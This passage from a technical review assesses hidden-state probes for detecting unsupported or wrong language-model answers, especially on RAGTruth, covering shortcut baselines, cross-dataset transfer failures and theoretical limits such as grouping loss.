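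On question answering, response length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.712. Longer answers have more room for unsupported content, and one unsupported phrase is enough for the whole answer to be labelled unsupported. On the other two tasks, length is no better than guessing. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the pooled AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the overall result. They don't report this comparison for question answering alone, where it would matter most.

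Rare errors also lower a detector's F1. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote unsupported content in about 10% of their responses, and at the default threshold of 0.5 the probe's F1 on those models' responses was only 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall. Its AUROCs on them were 0.81 and 0.82. Suppose 42 of 450 responses are bad, and a detector catches 30 of them but also flags 80 of the 408 good ones. Its F1 is only 0.39 because most of its warnings are false. If half the responses were bad, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of 0.75. Current models probably make fewer errors than GPT-3.5 did on such texts, so most real uses will be closer to the first case.

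Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether a probe works on a model absent from its training data by refitting it with each of RAGTruth's six models left out in turn. In the strictest version, which also removed the test passages from training, the average change in AUROC was −0.003, and the worst for any single model was −0.018. However, all six models date from 2023 and may make similar mistakes in a similar style.

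They also tested the probes, without refitting, on HaluEval, a collection of supported and unsupported responses. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on its questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogues, so the low scores on summaries show that training on a task doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer to another dataset for the same task.

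### What a second model's success implies

Epistemic uncertainty, as Feature-Gaps defines it, depends on the answering model's probabilities, which an observer can't access. If one model writes "thirty days" with probability 0.99 and another writes the same words with probability 0.4, their uncertainty differs, but a Grounding Probe must give both answers the same score because it receives the same text.

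A probe on an observer therefore can't measure the author's uncertainty directly. It probably measures how the answer relates to the passage, which a user may well prefer. If the author misread the lease and confidently wrote "ninety", its uncertainty would be low, but an observer could still detect that ninety days is the landlord's period.

Two other explanations are possible. The probe may rely on traits of the response that correlate with errors, such as its length. Or the observer may find the same questions hard as the author does, so that its own uncertainty is similar to the author's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied this second possibility for questions without a supplied text. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another's. On full test sets,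 a model's own states had no reliable advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of questions, so one model's chance of success was a good proxy for another's.

On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states predicted whether its answer was correct slightly better than the other model's states did. In a version of the test with four models, the gain in AUROC, averaged over layers, was mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. There was no gain for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on facts depends on what each model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem can be judged from the problem itself. By that reasoning, answering from a supplied text should be closer to the maths case, because any model can read the facts in the text. Nobody has yet run their test with supplied texts.

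Other studies also find that detectors work nearly as well on text written by another model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers that models wrote from memory. They trained each probe together with small updates to the model's weights. Across five models, a detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better on other models' text.

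There are precedents for probing a separate model in this way, including with supplied texts, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of none. Xiong and colleagues had already applied RAGLens to other models' responses. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) have an open-weight model read an answer twice, with and without the documents, and train a classifier on how each token's hidden state changes. The method resembles LUMINA's, which swaps the documents, but it doesn't involve the model that wrote the answer. In their tests on RAGTruth's questions and HalluRAG, CORTEX located unsupported tokens better than versions of SAPLMA and RAGLens that they had adapted to score single tokens.

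Unlike these experiments, Gupta and Buscaldi's *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares author and observer on the same supplied-text answers with the same classifier, though on a small scale. Gupta and Buscaldi tried to find the first token of each unsupported stretch in Mistral 7B's answers to RAGTruth questions, using hidden states from either Mistral itself or an observer, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Because the observer was the smaller model, greater capability can't explain any advantage it had. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be 0.005 for random scores.

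| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Network on single tokens | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label-sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT encoder with label-sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The observer did better with three classifiers and worse with two. The test contains only 57 such first tokens, and each figure comes from one training run. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own answers, picking layers at random instead of by the usual criterion raised the same measure from 0.330 to 0.380 for the simplest classifier, a change about as large as the differences in the table. The paper's title claims more than these results support, but they are evidence against a large advantage for the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

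RAGTruth's test responses allow a larger but rougher comparison. RAGLens has an AUROC of 0.84 when it uses Llama 2 7B's hidden states to assess that model's own responses, and 0.90 when it does the same with Llama 2 13B. A Grounding Probe on Qwen2.5 14B's hidden states has 0.84 and 0.92 on responses by the same two Llama models. With 450 responses from each, differences of 0.02 could be chance. Qwen2.5 is also newer than Llama 2, and the two methods process hidden states differently, so these differences could be hiding an advantage from using the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run their own probe on those hidden states, which would have settled the question for the four open-weight models in RAGTruth.

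### What the extra labels buy

Feature-Gaps uses 256 labelled answers, while RAGTruth's training split has about 59 times as many. The published results don't show how much the extra labels help. The tests of Feature-Gaps used other datasets and mostly measured correctness, so its AUROCs can't be compared with the larger detectors' results for groundedness on RAGTruth.

Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments show that an unrestricted probe needs many labels. With the 14-billion-parameter observer, a logistic regression at its default setting on all 5,120 numbers ranked its 15,090 training responses almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the test responses was only 0.80. Reducing the input to 512 components raised this to 0.89, and penalising large weights more heavily worked just as well. If 15,090 labels are too few to fit 5,120 weights freely, the 256 that Feature-Gaps uses are far too few, which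 is a good reason for it to fit only three weights.

When errors are rare, a small sample contains few examples of them. Among 256 responses from a model with GPT-4's error rate on RAGTruth, only about 24 would contain anything unsupported, and the choice of both layers and weights would depend on those 24.

Having many labels doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. Rathmayr and colleagues trained similar probes on up to 428,619 answers to questions without passages. They labelled each answer by its overlap with the gold answer. On RAGTruth these probes reached only 0.64 to 0.72. They also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of components, so the labels account for only part of the shortfall. The shortfall was 0.08 to 0.21 against a probe that also used all the components.

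A user can fit a Grounding Probe without annotating anything, because RAGTruth's labels are public, and can keep using the probe when the answering model changes. Feature-Gaps needs new hidden states and new right-or-wrong labels for each answering model, but the user can label a few hundred answers drawn from their own documents, using their own definition of an error.

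## Tests on new datasets and against simple baselines

Anyone who fits a probe on RAGTruth's public labels and uses it on leases assumes it will work on documents unlike those in RAGTruth. Several groups have tested that assumption, and others have asked whether hidden-state detectors find any errors that a much simpler method would miss.

### A rule that looks only at the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) re-examined ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Llama 2 7B adds unsupported details to the dataset's business descriptions far more often than to summaries or answers, so they wrote a rule that flags every description and nothing else.

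The published figures are consistent with a test set of 450 responses, 150 per task, in which 123 of the descriptions, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries contain unsupported content. The rule flags 123 of these 226 responses (54%) and leaves 197 of the other 224 unflagged (88%). For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is the average of these two shares, here 0.71. The table compares the rule with the token-level version of ReDeEP.

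| Model | Task rule | ReDeEP, all tasks | ReDeEP, descriptions | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71–0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Most of ReDeEP's overall score could come from telling the tasks apart, which is easy to do from hidden states. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B's last layer identified the business descriptions without error. The best Grounding Probe depends less on the task, since it did almost as well within tasks as across them.

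Dubanowska and colleagues also fitted plain logistic regressions to the hidden state at a response's last token. These beat ReDeEP on all three tasks for Llama 2 7B, scoring 0.69 on questions. A logistic regression makes fuller use of the labels than ReDeEP does, but anyone who has the labels could fit one.

### From one dataset to another

ReDeEP's settings also depend on the dataset. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the settings tuned on Dolly lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72.

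Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors from RAGTruth on SQuAD. Llama 2 7B answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and Llama 3 70B compared its answers with reference answers. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Fitted or tuned on SQuAD | Fitted or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.67 | 0.48 |
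| SAPLMA | not reported | 0.55 |

They conclude that all the methods perform no better than chance on new data. But they appear to have computed some of these AUROCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores. Under that assumption, the published precision and recall for the sparse-autoencoder classifier on RAGTruth reproduce its published AUROC to four digits. In several other transfers, the same classifier flagged every response, so an AUROC computed from its yes-or-no predictions is exactly 0.5, however well its scores ranked the responses. The logistic-regression and random-forest figures fit the same pattern.

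This matters because a threshold can fail on new data even when the underlying scores still rank examples well. Lavi and colleagues' unanswerability direction misclassified most of MuSiQue's answerable questions until they reset its threshold. The logistic regression may likewise have ranked SQuAD answers better than its AUROC of 0.51 suggests. ReDeEP's and SAPLMA's AUROCs are also close to 0.5, but they seem to come from graded scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain all of the failure.

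The experiment also changed the definition of an error. RAGTruth's labels mark a long response as bad if any phrase lacks support, while the SQuAD labels record whether a short answer is correct. The logistic regressions also used only the last token, which Rathmayr and colleagues found much less informative than an average over the response. The results are strong evidence against assuming that a detector will transfer, but weaker evidence that no detector can.

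### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, 2026) looked for shortcuts that detectors could exploit because of how benchmarks are built. They tested 22 detectors with Llama 3.3 70B on six datasets, and the most promising ones with 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a right and a wrong answer, so a detector could learn to recognise differences in wording.

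To measure how well wording alone distinguishes wrong answers from reference answers, they built a control that compares the word frequencies of the two without using a model's internal states. The table compares this control with two supervised probes. DRIFT, their own probe, is a logistic regression on how the hidden state changes between four upper layers. Their version of SAPLMA replaces the original network with a logistic regression on one layer.

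| Dataset | Answers in the prompt | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal cases | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | no | not applicable | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The best evidence of a shortcut is a second run on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and DRIFT's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. The control is harder to interpret because it uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have unless the prompt included it.

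Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth "a concrete unsolved benchmark for activation-based detection" and write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. But their own table gives 0.78 for a method based on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another. The claim also conflicts with the AUROCs of about 0.88 that RAGLens and the Grounding Probes reached on the same benchmark.

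The size of the experiment may explain much of the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 for fitting and 100 for testing, while Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their probe on 15,090. With about 30 of the 100 test responses in the smaller class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish most of the detectors. It is still odd that no supervised probe benefited from the differences between tasks. Perhaps the sample left out the business descriptions, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as news and questions.

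On HaluBench, which has questions from several fields, SAPLMA and DRIFT averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. The best single probe reached nearly its full accuracy there with only 20 labelled examples. The difference it detects must therefore be large, and the control's 0.77 suggests that part of it is in the wording.

DRIFT hardly transferred to new datasets. Its AUROC was about 0.60 or less for 29 of the 30 pairs of different training and test datasets. The exception was 0.73, when it was fitted on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. When it was fitted on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, it scored 0.31, so it usually rated right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

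### What the question alone predicts

A detector can also do well by recognising hard questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied closed-book questions and detectors that predict an error before the model has answered. They divide the information in a hidden state into a question side, such as the topic, which any model could recognise, and a model side, such as whether this particular model learned the fact. If $A$ measures how well a detector predicts errors, they estimate the contribution of the model side by subtraction:

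$$A(\text{model side}) \approx A(\text{both}) - A(\text{question side}).$$

For example, if a probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and a predictor that saw only the question had 0.74, the difference of 0.06 would be attributed to information about the model.

They describe three ways in which a question can reveal whether the answer will be marked wrong:

- Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. Daniel Bernoulli worked in more than one field, but only "physics" counts as correct.
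- Models are better at some topics than others. Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some domains of one dataset and nearly everything wrong in others.
- A guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a guess on an open question is almost always wrong.

They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on such cues, and that detectors relying on them generalise badly. HotpotQA, which they list among the datasets that mix question types, is also one of the three datasets on which Bakman and colleagues tested Feature-Gaps. Those tests did not include a predictor that uses only the question.

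The subtraction understates the detectors' value, because it credits the question with any information that both sides share. If a model is weak on history, a detector that flags history questions has learned something true and useful about that model. It will fail only when it is used on a new mix of topics or on a model with different weaknesses.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe for correctness with baselines that use only features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher over all questions and 2.5 points lower within the category of obscure facts, and both differences are within the noise. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it, whereas refusing is the model's own decision, which its hidden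 states must encode. Ashuach and colleagues' finding that another model's hidden states usually predict a model's success as well as its own do also fits this explanation.

### What hidden states add to the model's output

A detector may work well and still be redundant. To find out, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong baseline without hidden states and then measured the improvement from adding them. The baseline combines five kinds of information:

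1. the answer itself,
2. surface features such as its length,
3. the text of the response,
4. token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers,
5. the prompt.

A logistic regression turns each of the five kinds of feature into a score, and another combines the scores. The full detector adds a sixth score from a hidden-state probe.

Both of their tasks are closed-book and about cybersecurity. In the first, a model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but wrong identifier isn't counted as an error. The second task is multiple choice. The last column of the table gives the gain as a fraction of the distance between the baseline's AUROC and a perfect AUROC of 1.

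| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

A better probe for Qwen raised its gain on identifiers to 0.004. The gains on that task are tiny because the baseline is nearly perfect. For Qwen, the identifier string alone gives an AUROC of 0.983, presumably because the model repeatedly makes up the same identifiers. Hidden states close about the same fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in all four rows.

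The gain from hidden states also depends on the baseline. For Llama on multiple choice, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option. It fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full response, because Llama often explains its choice. Many published comparisons use a single output-based score as the baseline, so they probably overstate what hidden states add.

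But the probe takes less computation than the baseline, because it needs only the hidden states from one run rather than several sampled answers to each question. On multiple choice, the probe alone also did slightly better. Hidden states can therefore be worth using in place of the baseline, even where they add little to everything else.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests how much of a probe's signal is just the model's confidence. At each position in Wikipedia text, the probes predicted the model's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss fell from 0.51 to 0.29 after controlling for the probability of the model's most likely token and the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation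 on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

Some of that overlap comes from the choice of target, because the loss is exactly $-\ln$ of the model's confidence whenever its most likely token is the one that came next. Labels from a human or a judge aren't calculated from the model's confidence, so the 60% can't be applied directly to a detector of wrong answers.

The signal that remains varies greatly between models. Carmichael's corrected correlations are 0.31 for Mistral 7B, 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Feature-Gaps' scores for models from the same three families run in the opposite order, with an average PRR of 51 for Mistral, 57 for Qwen and 64 for Llama. Either token loss is a poor guide to errors in answers, or much of Feature-Gaps' success on Llama comes from confidence. To tell which, one could add perplexity to Feature-Gaps' regression as a fourth input and check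 how much the three directions still contribute.

Carmichael also applied a probe fitted on Wikipedia text to question answering without refitting it. When the probe flagged 20% of cases, it caught about one in eight of the errors that a confidence monitor missed. As the result is worded, this is fewer than the one in five that random flagging would catch, so it is weak evidence that the probe transfers.

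### What 50 labels can do

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, originally reported that 50 labelled multiple-choice questions were enough to find a direction for correctness. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right one, and then averaged the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\Big[h(q_i, a_i^{\text{right}}) - \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} h(q_i, a_{ik}^{\text{wrong}})\Big].$$

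To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state had the largest dot product with $v$. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave the correct answer to 45–80% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 35–48% for choosing the option whose text the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions, the figures were 72–81% and 29–40%. Using 100 labels did not help, and a logistic regression on the same labels did about as well as the subtraction.

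The baseline was weak because it scored each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The current version of the paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models and adds a baseline that shows the model lettered options and uses its output probabilities to choose a letter. The direction does worse than that baseline in all 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark, and TruthfulQA is the only exception.

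As in the original result, 50 labels may well still be enough to find a direction that separates right from wrong options. However, the new baseline removes most of the evidence that the direction contains information the output lacks. It makes sense that the direction would still help on TruthfulQA, since a common misconception can be the most probable answer. A model that prefers "thirty" because that is the figure in most leases would be a similar case. But the text control has an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so wording might account for part of this advantage.

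In the first version, Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to choose between five free-form answers to trivia questions. This did not improve accuracy, which was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the change in format, because the direction came from short options and the model's own answers were often full sentences.

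Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much a probe can gain from thousands of labels. They used three models and three collections of paired true and false texts, with 4,135 to 20,000 examples each. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.83. Correcting it for the spread within each class raised this to 0.92, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.95. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such advantage for logistic regression with 50 questions, so a small sample may not support much more than the mean difference.

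Their most striking result is that removing the mean difference from the hidden states reduces detection to chance, with an AUROC of 0.499. For a logistic regression this must happen on any dataset. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a false text and 0 for a true one, $\bar y$ the share of false texts, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the class averages. If all the weights are zero and the intercept matches $\bar y$, the gradient of the loss is

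$$\sum_i (\bar y - y_i)\,x_i = -n\,\bar y(1-\bar y)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Removing the mean difference makes $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, so the gradient at zero weights is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best fit and the classifier learns nothing. The 0.499 would therefore be the same even if the mean difference held only a small part of the signal, so the 0.83 is better evidence that it holds a large part.

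The paired texts also raise the problem that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found with HaluEval, the source of one of the three collections. Lee, Seo and Lim checked that length alone gives an AUROC of at most 0.61, but that check doesn't cover differences in wording. They limit their conclusions to paired examples, and found that the mean differences from different datasets were close to orthogonal. A direction fitted on one collection would therefore be of little use on another.

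### From closed-book questions to supplied texts

Dubanowska and colleagues' tests all used supplied texts, as did Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test on RAGTruth. Seo, Li and Armstrong's studies used questions without a supplied text, so their results apply only partly to answers drawn from one.

In closed-book answering, a question's topic matters because it affects whether the model learned the fact. Topic should matter less when the prompt supplies the text, such as a lease. Seo and colleagues attribute errors on datasets like SQuAD more to poor comprehension than to missing knowledge. But a long lease with many cross-references is hard for any model, so the corresponding baseline would be a predictor that is given the question and the passage but nothing about the model or its answer.

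Hidden states may add more to output-based uncertainty when the model is given a text. Soudani and colleagues found that output-based uncertainty tends to fall when a model gets any document, even if its answer is wrong, which would weaken the output baseline. But a supplied text also allows another lightweight baseline, a separate model that checks the answer against the text. In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, adding their best probe to one such model, the text classifier LettuceDetect, closed 44% of the gap between LettuceDetect's AUROC on RAGTruth and a perfect 1. This is far more than in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is rough because LettuceDetect has no access to output probabilities and the probe reads the hidden states of a model that didn't write the answers.

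### Where detectors transfer, and how to test it

Some detectors do work on datasets they weren't fitted on. Kamiński and colleagues' probes for unanswerable questions worked on both SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue when fitted on only one of them. Grounding Probes fitted on RAGTruth did well on HaluEval's questions. Quirks specific to HaluEval can't explain that result, though quirks it shares with RAGTruth could have helped. Feature-Gaps kept much of its accuracy when fitted on one of its three datasets and tested on another.

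According to *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted on a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics from hidden states more accurately than the language model does in its written answer. It can also do this for a statistic with no labels, by learning from other statistics. This suggests that hidden states can hold information missing from the output, but estimating a number is a different task from recognising a wrong answer.

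The successful error detectors had either a narrow target with the same meaning in both datasets or a large and varied training set. Dubanowska and colleagues likewise recommend detecting specific kinds of hallucination, such as a model answering from memory instead of the text, rather than hallucination in general. A detector's performance can also depend on the mix of errors in a dataset. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states for one kind of hallucination form distinct clusters, while those for another largely overlap with the hidden states for factual answers.

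Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to compare every detector with naive rules and simple linear probes, and to tune it on one dataset and evaluate it on another. They also suggest checking whether a detector can locate the wrong part of an answer and handle negation. Earlier researchers had found that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

A convincing test of Feature-Gaps would also keep the definition of an error the same when the documents change, and report ranking performance separately from the effect of the chosen threshold. It would include perplexity and a text checker in the same regression as the three directions, fit it on the same 256 labels, and repeat the whole procedure on different samples of 256.

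Sampling several answers to each question would remove most of the shortcuts. If a model answers a question about a lease with "sixty" six times and "ninety" four times, we can test whether the detector ranks the wrong answers above the right ones within that question. The lease, the question and the task are the same for all ten answers, so any score based only on them has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. However, this test leaves out every question on which the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

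## Errors and ambiguities that hidden states cannot separate

Better labels, larger samples or a stronger classifier could improve most of the detectors tested so far. But a score computed from hidden states can only use the information in those states, and a score computed from three dot products can use even less.

### The best possible ranking

Let $p(h)$ be the share of right answers among all answers with hidden state $h$. No score computed from $h$ can rank errors better than $1-p(h)$. To see why, take one answer with state $a$ and another with state $b$. The chance that only the first is right is $p(a)(1-p(b))$, and the chance that only the second is right is $p(b)(1-p(a))$. If $p(a)$ is greater than $p(b)$, the first chance is larger, so a score that rates $a$ as riskier will misorder most such pairs in which exactly one answer is right.

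The same argument applies to Feature-Gaps, with its three dot products in place of $h$. In the made-up example below, a model has answered 100 questions about tenants' notice periods.

| Answer | Number | Right | Honesty, reliance, comprehension | Another number in $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's period, from the lease | 60 | 60 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Landlord's period, from the lease | 20 | 0 | 2, 1, 1 | −1 |
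| Common period from memory, same as the lease's | 5 | 5 | 2, −1, 0 | 1 |
| Common period from memory, different from the lease's | 15 | 0 | 2, −1, 0 | −1 |

The number in the last column separates right from wrong perfectly, so a score that used it would have an AUROC of 1. The three features only divide the answers into a group of 80, of which 75% are right, and a group of 20, of which 25% are right. A score based on these features can't have an AUROC above 0.68, no matter how many labels are used to fit the weights.

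The ceiling for the full hidden state is probably much higher. Different texts usually produce at least slightly different states, so a state could in principle contain nearly all the information in the text, though no more than that, because the model computes the state from the text. In practice, a simple probe trained on few labels will fall well short of this ceiling.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for probes that follow a model's reasoning step by step. If every step of a solution is labeled by whether the final answer is correct, the best possible probe outputs the probability of a correct answer given the hidden states so far. This equals the probability given the full text so far only if the hidden states keep everything in the text that bears on the outcome, a condition the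 paper does not test. The paper also proves that a probe can't exactly recover a quantity that depends on later steps unless the text so far already determines it.

A correctness label does not record how a wrong solution failed. In their experiments, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters attempted hard maths problems, and the team restarted each wrong solution from many intermediate points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. The wrong solutions fell into three groups. In some, the model almost never succeeded from any point. In others, it could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, it could have succeeded until one step ruined the solution.

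A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77–0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text. The table shows how often the probe gave a wrong solution at least a 50% probability of being right.

| Model | Out of reach from the start | Ruined by one step | Recoverable throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 81% | 47% |

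The probe was well calibrated overall, meaning its estimates matched the actual share of right answers. But it was worst at catching the failures that another attempt would be least likely to fix.

A probe with a different training design reversed part of this pattern. For the 8B model, the correctness probe rated a solution ruined by one step as safer than a recoverable one 76% of the time, while the other probe did so 40% of the time. The probes had the same architecture but differed in their labels, whether they could look ahead to later steps, how they weighted the steps and their training schedule, so the labels may not be the cause of the reversal. But both probes read the same hidden states, so how a probe ranks these failures depends partly on its training.

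### Upper and lower bounds

Bakman and colleagues derive an upper bound on uncertainty from the distance between hidden states. An upper bound can show that uncertainty is low but not that it is high, because the true value could be zero even when the bound is large. Showing that uncertainty is high requires a lower bound, which must be above zero to rule anything out. A lower bound of 2, for example, rules out a well-informed model.

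In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use iterative prompting to obtain a lower bound on the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from its ignorance. They ask a question, add the model's answer to the prompt and ask again. They reason that a perfect model would give the same probabilities whether or not it had seen an earlier answer, so any dependence between the answers is a sign of ignorance.

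Let $P(y_1, y_2)$ be the model's joint distribution over two successive answers, with $P_1$ and $P_2$ the distributions of each alone, and let $P^*$ be the true distribution. If a perfect model's answers are independent, then

$$\text{KL}\big(P(y_1,y_2)\,\big\|\,P^*(y_1)P^*(y_2)\big) = I(Y_1;Y_2) + \text{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P^*) + \text{KL}(P_2\,\|\,P^*).$$

The KL terms on the right can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at least the mutual information $I(Y_1;Y_2)$, which measures the dependence between the answers. Computing this bound doesn't require knowing $P^*$. Suppose the model first outputs "sixty" or "ninety" with equal probability, and then repeats that answer 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.37. It would be 0 if the first answer had no effect on the second.

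But the bound applies to the two answers together. Suppose someone asks for "the notice period" without saying whose, and a perfect model would also answer "sixty" half the time and "ninety" the other half. The model's first answer then has no epistemic uncertainty, and all of the 0.37 comes from its tendency to copy. A model that always answers "ninety" has a mutual information of 0, even if that answer is wrong.

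Grouping loss provides a different lower bound. It measures how much the true chance of being right varies among answers that get the same score. Let $c(s)$ be the share of right answers at score $s$, and let $p^*(x)$ be the chance that an answer is right given everything in $x$, which here means the question, the text and the answer. With squared error, the grouping loss is

$$GL = \mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-c(s))^2\big].$$

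In the 100-answer example, anyone who read the lease could tell which answers were right, so $p^*$ is always 0 or 1. The best score from the three features is 0.75 for one group and 0.25 for the other. This score is perfectly calibrated, but its grouping loss is 0.19.

In general $p^*$ is unknown, but one can divide labelled answers into regions and compare accuracy with the average score in each. If $w_j$ is the share of answers in region $j$ and $r_j$ is its accuracy minus its average score, then

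$$GL \ge \sum_j w_j r_j^2,$$

because the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. Suppose half of the 100 answers concern leases with separate periods for tenant and landlord. In that half, accuracy is 0.50 and the average score is 0.65. In the other half, accuracy is 0.80 and the average score is again 0.65. The bound is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, enough to show that the score overlooks something about leases with two periods, but far below the full 0.19.

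Chance differences in accuracy also raise the estimate, especially when labels are scarce. With 16 answers per region, they would add about 0.01 here. *Beyond calibration* (2022) introduced an estimator that corrects for this bias, and found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) presents estimators of grouping loss that need fewer samples and approach the true value as data accumulates. The paper reports substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence on questions with inherent randomness, and less in larger and instruction-tuned models. Using the estimates to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

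Grouping loss is part of a model's epistemic error when the score is that model's own confidence. If a separate error detector produces the score, grouping loss measures what the detector fails to capture, which is little evidence about the answering model's knowledge.

Grouping loss also limits how much a better threshold can help. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes cases where recalibrating a score removes most of the harm from bad decisions from cases where grouping loss causes most of it. The lease example is the second kind, because all 80 answers have a score of 0.75 and no threshold can withhold the 20 wrong ones without also withholding the correct ones.

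### Errors that resemble knowledge

When a model misreads a clause, the error may leave little trace in the features a detector uses, because the model still found an answer and used it in the normal way. Cheang and colleagues studied a closed-book version of this problem. They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 incomplete sentences, such as one about a person's place of birth, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them.

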